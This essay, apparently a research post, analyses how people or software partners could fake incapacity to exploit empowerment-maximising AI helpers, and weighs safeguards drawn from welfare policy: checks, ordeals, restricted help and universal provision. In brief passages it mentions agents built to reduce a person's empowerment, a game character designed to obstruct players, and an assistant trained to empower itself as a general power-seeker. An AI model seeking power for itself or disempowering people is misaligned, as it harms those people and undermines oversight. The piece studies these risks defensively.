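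Someone has to decide whom the helper empowers, and that choice can do harm even if the partner never deceives the helper. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* warns that the method can easily be aimed at one chosen person, and urges care in choosing that person because power has been distributed unequally in the past. A designer could also train the assistant to empower itself. Ellis and colleagues warn that this would create a general power-seeking agent, though they say their method doesn't pose this risk.

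Reversing the sign of the reward produces an agent that tries to reduce someone's empowerment. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* warns that people could use such an agent to handicap political opponents.

*New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean* (Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius, 2018) describes a character in a dungeon game that was programmed to increase its own empowerment and reduce the player's. In earlier work, a similar rule that increased the player's empowerment had produced a companion. When the researchers changed the level or the character's abilities, the character found new ways to obstruct the player under the same rule.

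The character calculated its moves as if the player acted at random, so it didn't need to know what the player wanted. Someone using the method against a real opponent wouldn't need to know the opponent's goals either, but they would need a good model of what the opponent could do. Guckelsberger and colleagues ran a qualitative study in a small game, so their results are weak evidence of how well this would work elsewhere.

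If the objective is reversed so that the agent tries to reduce a person's empowerment, looking weak can attract harm. Shutting one of a person's two doors removes one bit of empowerment, while shutting one of eight removes only 0.19 bits. An agent that could shut only one door would therefore choose the person who seemed to have two.

### Possible safeguards

A helper that counts the neighbour's power has a reason to refuse the burglar. Suppose he wants the coma pill so he can slip it into her tea, and each of them can achieve 100 goals. If the helper adds up −1/*X* for both, it gives him the pill only if the chance that he uses it is below about *v* in a million per step, the same limit as for self-harm. If the helper counts only the burglar's power, it has no such limit, because the pill just gives him another option.

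The helper accepts more risk when the thing requested is more useful. If a car would double the number of goals he can reach from 100 to 200, the helper provides it unless the chance of his putting her in a coma with it exceeds about 1 in 20,000 per step. A would-be tyrant would also find further help increasingly hard to justify, because the rule proposed by Heitzig and Potham favours people with less power.

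If the helper also takes victims' power into account, this protects them only from harms that reduce their power as measured. If the burglar reads the neighbour's diary, she can still go everywhere she could before, so the measure misses the harm. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* found that a helper that ignores bystanders can harm them even when its user is honest.

A designer could instead forbid the helper from doing certain things, such as unlocking a room without its owner's consent. The helper wouldn't need to estimate the burglar's aims to follow this rule, so the burglar would gain nothing by disguising them, though he might claim to be the owner. Salge and Polani object to rules written in ordinary language because even lawyers disagree about what counts as harm. A rule about doors and owners is easier to apply than "do no harm", but it covers much less and would still let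 the helper hand the burglar a ladder.

Strict rules can also go wrong in extreme cases. Salge and Polani imagine a robot that must either scratch one person or let every robot on Earth be destroyed. Under a strict reading of Asimov's laws, it must allow the destruction, even though people would then lose all the help and protection robots provide.

A designer could also screen the list of goals, using the weights described by Heitzig and Potham to exclude harmful ones. If "be in the neighbour's room" has a weight of zero, unlocking that room adds nothing to the burglar's power. The list is the same for everyone, so a disguise doesn't help him.

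But if the neighbour's room also leads to the fire escape, unlocking it counts toward empowerment again, because reaching the fire escape is a legitimate goal. The helper would have to judge what each person wanted in order to let an honest person through and keep the burglar out, and the burglar would again benefit from pretending to be honest.

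## How does this compare with checking claims or making them costly?

People who hand out aid have dealt with feigned need for much longer than robots have. They have four main remedies: check the claim, make claiming costly, give help that only needy people value, or give to everybody. Suppose help is worth *b* to someone who could manage without it, a false claim succeeds with probability *p*, and making the claim costs *c*. If an honest person in the same position would get help worth *h* anyway, then

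payoff from feigning = *pb* − *c* − *h*.

For the flatmate who pretends he can't work the washing machine, *b* is 4, *p* is 1 and the other terms are zero. Checking claims lowers *p*, an unpleasant application process raises *c*, a different kind of help lowers *b*, and helping everyone raises *h*.

None of this deals with need that is real but avoidable. In 1975 the economist James Buchanan described this problem as the Samaritan's dilemma. A helper who can't bear to see someone go without will help whether or not that person made an effort, so the person has little reason to make one. The helper would do better to commit to refusing, but that commitment is hard to keep when the time comes. A flatmate who never bothered to learn how the machine works doesn't have to lie, and would pass any honest test of ignorance. A helper that maximises empowerment has the same weakness, because it measures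 the options a person lacks now and ignores how they came to lack them.

### Checking the claim

Need is often hard to observe, so governments check something that tends to go with it. The economist George Akerlof called this tagging in a 1978 paper, republished as *The economics of “tagging” as applied to the optimal income tax* (2009). A government tags groups that are needy on average, for instance by age or employment status, and gives them their own tax schedule. It can then afford relatively high payments without steep taxes on extra earnings. Akerlof compares tagging with a negative income tax, which pays people with low incomes and treats everyone on the same income alike.

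Leach (2003), in *Redistributing Income through Tagging and Targeting*, describes tags as characteristics that people can't manipulate. By that standard, the length of a robot's arm is a good tag and the number of cups it drops is a poor one.

Most checks also accept some false claims and reject some true ones. *An Agency Model of Welfare and Disability Assistance* adds that the accuracy of checks depends on how hard social workers try, which the government can discover only through expensive audits.

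The people who check claims can also cheat. Colombia used a household survey to give each family a poverty score from 0 to 100, and urban families with 47 or less qualified for subsidised health insurance. Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, examined the records of about 18 million people interviewed between 1994 and 2003. Local officials received the scoring formula some time after July 1997. In the records from 1998 onwards, the number of people drops sharply just above a score of 47, and this drop grew over time. National household surveys that had no bearing on benefits show no such drop.

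Camacho and Conover also looked for families in the same municipality and month with almost identical answers. They flagged about 415,000 people, 97% of whom scored below 47. In a national survey, about half the population scored below 47. One municipality recorded interviews with roughly 45,000 people on a single day, all with a score of 31 and the same supervisor. Individual households may have lied too, but they could hardly have coordinated that. The drop at 47 was larger where mayoral elections were more closely contested, which suggests that politicians were trading eligibility for votes.

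A helper that relies on a third party to certify its partner's abilities has the same weakness. If the company that supplies a software agent also reports what the agent can do, the company may gain from understating the agent's abilities. Secrecy is also harder to keep, because a partner with a copy of the helper can test claims on it until one works.

Manipulation isn't inevitable, though. Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2020), in *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests*, worked with the Indonesian government on a census of 25 million households that determines who gets aid. In randomly chosen provinces, the census included a question about flat-screen televisions, and in the rest it included one about the number of rooms. A second random draw determined whether it included a question about mobile-phone SIM cards or modern toilets.

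Six months later, a separate survey found that households in provinces where people had been asked about televisions were 15% less likely to report owning one. But television sales had not fallen there, and Banerjee and colleagues estimate that at least 96% of the drop came from underreporting. The difference had disappeared a year later. The questions about rooms, toilets and SIM cards had no detectable effect on what people reported owning.

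Indonesia kept its formula secret and used 34 characteristics, so a household couldn't tell how much one television mattered. That probably explains part of the contrast with Colombia. The study didn't measure lying on the census itself, so it can't show that people answered honestly when benefits were at stake. But it does show that they changed what they said more readily than what they bought. A helper should therefore be safer relying on behaviour that is hard to change, such as whether its partner goes without something it wants, than on behaviour that is easy to fake, such as lying on a sofa.

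### Making claims costly

Baby birds beg loudly for food, and the biologist Charles Godfray showed in 1991 how this can be an honest signal of need. Begging has to harm the chick in some way, and food has to be worth more to a hungry chick than to a well-fed one. The hungry chick then gains from begging harder, while its well-fed sibling would lose more from the extra begging than it would gain from the extra food.

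In *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982) make a similar argument for what they call ordeals, such as tedious paperwork. If a benefit is worth 100 to one applicant and 10 to another, an ordeal with a burden of 11 for each deters only the second.

Help with the washing is worth 10 to a flatmate who can't do it and 4 to one who can. If asking for help requires a sacrifice worth between 4 and 10, only the flatmate who needs it will ask. But if the sacrifice is the same for both, the one who needs help has to give up at least the 4 that a pretender would have saved. If he gives up 4, he ends up with 6, the same as an able flatmate who does his own washing.

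Ordeals work better when they are harder on pretenders than on people in real need. Nichols and Zeckhauser discuss a case in which Medicaid, the American health programme, would pay for a sick girl's care only if she stayed in hospital. President Reagan waived the rule because she preferred to be at home. They don't object to the exception, but point out that most very sick people would choose hospital anyway, while people who are only slightly ill would hate it.

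In *Self-Targeting*, Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2014) tested whether a much smaller cost would be enough. An Indonesian programme paid very poor families about $130 a year for six years if they passed a test based on their possessions. In 200 villages, officials listed households that might qualify and tested them at home. In another 200, meetings explained whom the programme was for, and households that wanted to apply had to travel to a registration site and queue for the same test. The average household spent about $1.70 in time and fares to apply.

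| | Tested at home | Had to apply |
|---|---|---|
| Poorest 5% of households that received the benefit | 7% | 16% |
| Better-off half of households that received the benefit | 2.5% | 1% |

Most better-off households did not apply. About 61% of households applied at the 5th percentile of consumption, 39% at the median and 10% at the 95th. Alatas and colleagues attribute this mainly to richer households expecting to fail the test. They estimate that the same budget reduced poverty by 29% to 41% more when people had to apply, even after counting the cost of applying.

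Money alone doesn't explain who stayed away. A median household had a 3.6% chance of passing. That chance was worth about $28 over six years, far more than $1.70, yet most such households didn't apply. Impatience would account for some of this. If people value money a year away at half its present worth, about 44% of the population would be right not to apply. Embarrassment or simple reluctance may account for the rest.

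When Alatas and colleagues moved the registration site further away, fewer people applied, but the applicants were no poorer. One possible reason is that richer people can take a bus, so extra distance may be harder on the poor. Even where they could apply, 84% of the poorest households got nothing from the scheme.

Other helpers can also benefit from combining a small ordeal with a fairly good check. Suppose a check lets an able flatmate through 10% of the time. His lie is then worth only 0.4 on average, so an ordeal with a burden of just over 0.4 deters him. If the check also wrongly refuses people who really can't do their washing 5% of the time, they each lose 0.5 on average from refusals and 0.4 from the ordeal. That total of 0.9 is much less than the 4 they would each lose if the helper relied on an ordeal alone.

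Queues wouldn't deter false claims by software, because a program can wait in a thousand at once without missing anything. A claim would have to use up something the program needs for its own task, such as a limited allowance of computing time. That would hurt an honest program with a small allowance more than a dishonest one with a large allowance.

### Help that only the needy value

The form of help can also deter pretenders. Nichols and Zeckhauser imagine a $5,000 cash benefit for people who report an income of $1,000. The truly poor spend $2,000 on cheap housing. Some claimants have another $9,000 they don't report, and they spend $4,000 on better housing. If the government replaces $2,000 of the cash with cheap housing, the poor lose nothing, but the pretenders get housing they wouldn't have chosen.

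A restriction that people dislike can leave them better off. In another example, one person earns 2 per unit of effort and another earns 1. The government sees only their incomes, so the high earner could work less and collect the low earner's benefit. The government can transfer at most 1.25 before the high earner would prefer to do this. If it also forbids recipients to earn more than 3.6, the transfer can rise to 1.575, because the limit is harder on the high earner, who could reach 3.6 with half the low earner's effort and would like to earn much more. The low earner would rather earn about 4.2 but gains more from the larger transfer than the limit takes away.

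A card of washing-machine settings is this kind of help, since it is useless to someone who already knows the settings. The copilot trained by Du and colleagues has a similar effect, because a pilot that does nothing lands much less often with it than a capable pilot does alone. But a pilot that really can't steer gets the same poor help.

Nichols and Zeckhauser warn that programmes designed by well-off people may provide better goods than poor people would buy for themselves, which attracts pretenders. A household robot that irons shirts on top of giving the help a person needs would attract them for the same reason.

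### Giving to everyone

*Targeting and Universalism* (2017) describes universal provision as giving a benefit to the whole population as a basic right, instead of deciding who is eligible. Nobody gains by pretending to need help, because everyone gets the same help.

The drawback of ignoring claimed need is that some help goes to people who don't need it. A robot that splits 20 hours a week equally among ten people gives each of them 2 hours. If only two of them need help, they could have had 10 hours each. This matters much less for help that takes almost no effort to copy, such as instructions or a translation. A software helper could give those to everyone and check claims only for work that takes up its time.

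### Where empowerment-based help fits

Empowerment-based help most resembles a means-tested cash benefit, which depends on how poor the applicant is but not on what the money is for. Similarly, the helper responds to how able its partner seems, as in the door-and-crate example, but ignores the partner's stated goals.

The comparison fails because a helper can watch its partner all the time. Indonesia's census takes place about every three years, and a family can hide its television for an afternoon. A flatmate who pretends to a household robot that he has a bad back has to keep it up all week. If he gives up cycling to work, which he values at 5, to get out of washing, which he values at 4, he loses more than he gains. Someone whose back really hurts wouldn't have cycled anyway, so only the pretender gives something up.

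That works only if the robot observes enough of his life and applies his claim to everything he does. A robot that never leaves the laundry room would have no information about the bicycle. Claims of ignorance are easier to keep up, because pretending not to understand a washing machine needn't stop him doing anything else. Honest people lose privacy, and someone whose back hurts only on some days could look like a fraud.

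A helper can also choose the form of help as it goes. It might point out a door handle, then loosen it, and hold the door open only if that fails. A welfare office, by contrast, usually has to choose between cash and housing for thousands of people at once.

A helper that only maximises empowerment has no reason to impose an ordeal or a restriction. Making someone queue reduces what they can do now. The queue's benefit is that it deters other people from lying, and the helper's calculation misses this if it takes each partner's apparent ability as given. A designer who wanted ordeals would have to add them as a separate rule.

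### Testing, teaching and switching

The calculations below use the flatmates' made-up values, so they show how the costs arise and not how large they would be in practice.

The helper could ask its partner to try first. This stops a purely spoken lie, but the partner can still fail on purpose. Delaying help is a better test because it gives an able partner a reason to do the job, whether he lies about his ability or stages a failure. Suppose clean clothes are worth 10, the effort of washing them subtracts 4, and each step of delay lowers their value by 1%. A pretender who expects to wait 51 steps or more then does better to wash them himself.

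The person who really can't do the washing has to wait just as long and loses 4 of the 10 units. For a job that takes away only 1 unit, a wait of 11 steps is enough, and the person loses about 1 unit. Waiting therefore suits small chores, but it would be cruel to impose it on someone who says they can't breathe.

Teaching blocks feigned ignorance. Suppose a lesson on using a washing machine takes 1 unit of the learner's time. A flatmate who lies about not knowing how to use it loses that unit and still has to do his own washing. One who really didn't know can do his own washing from then on, which also solves Buchanan's problem of people who never bother to learn. The lesson doesn't help someone who can't do the washing because of a bad back, and he loses 1 unit of time too.

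The helper could do the washing for anyone who still can't manage after three lessons, but a pretender could then fail all three on purpose, losing 3 units once to save 4 every week. Continuing to watch him would help only if he sometimes had a reason to use the machine when he thought nobody was looking.

Du and colleagues propose a hybrid that would switch between goal inference and empowerment. It would protect against invented goals only while using empowerment, which they recommend when goals are hard to infer or a wrong guess is too risky.

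If the helper switched methods whenever its partner stood still, the partner could choose the method by standing still. Switching based on the task would be harder to manipulate. For example, the helper could infer its partner's goals when fetching a cup but not when unlocking a neighbour's door.

Switching doesn't block feigned incapacity, since both methods depend on what the partner seems able to do. It can also delay help for someone who is really stuck. In the grid world where blocks trapped a person in the centre, a hybrid that abandoned a short, correct list of goals in one case in five would add about 0.45 steps on average.

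Tolerating a few pretenders sometimes wastes less than deterring them. Suppose each successful lie wastes 4 units of the helper's time, and a small burden combined with a check takes 0.9 units from each person who really needs help. If this deters every pretender, it is worthwhile only when more than about 18% of claims would otherwise be false. A wait that deters every pretender but takes 4 units from each person in need is worthwhile only when more than half would be.
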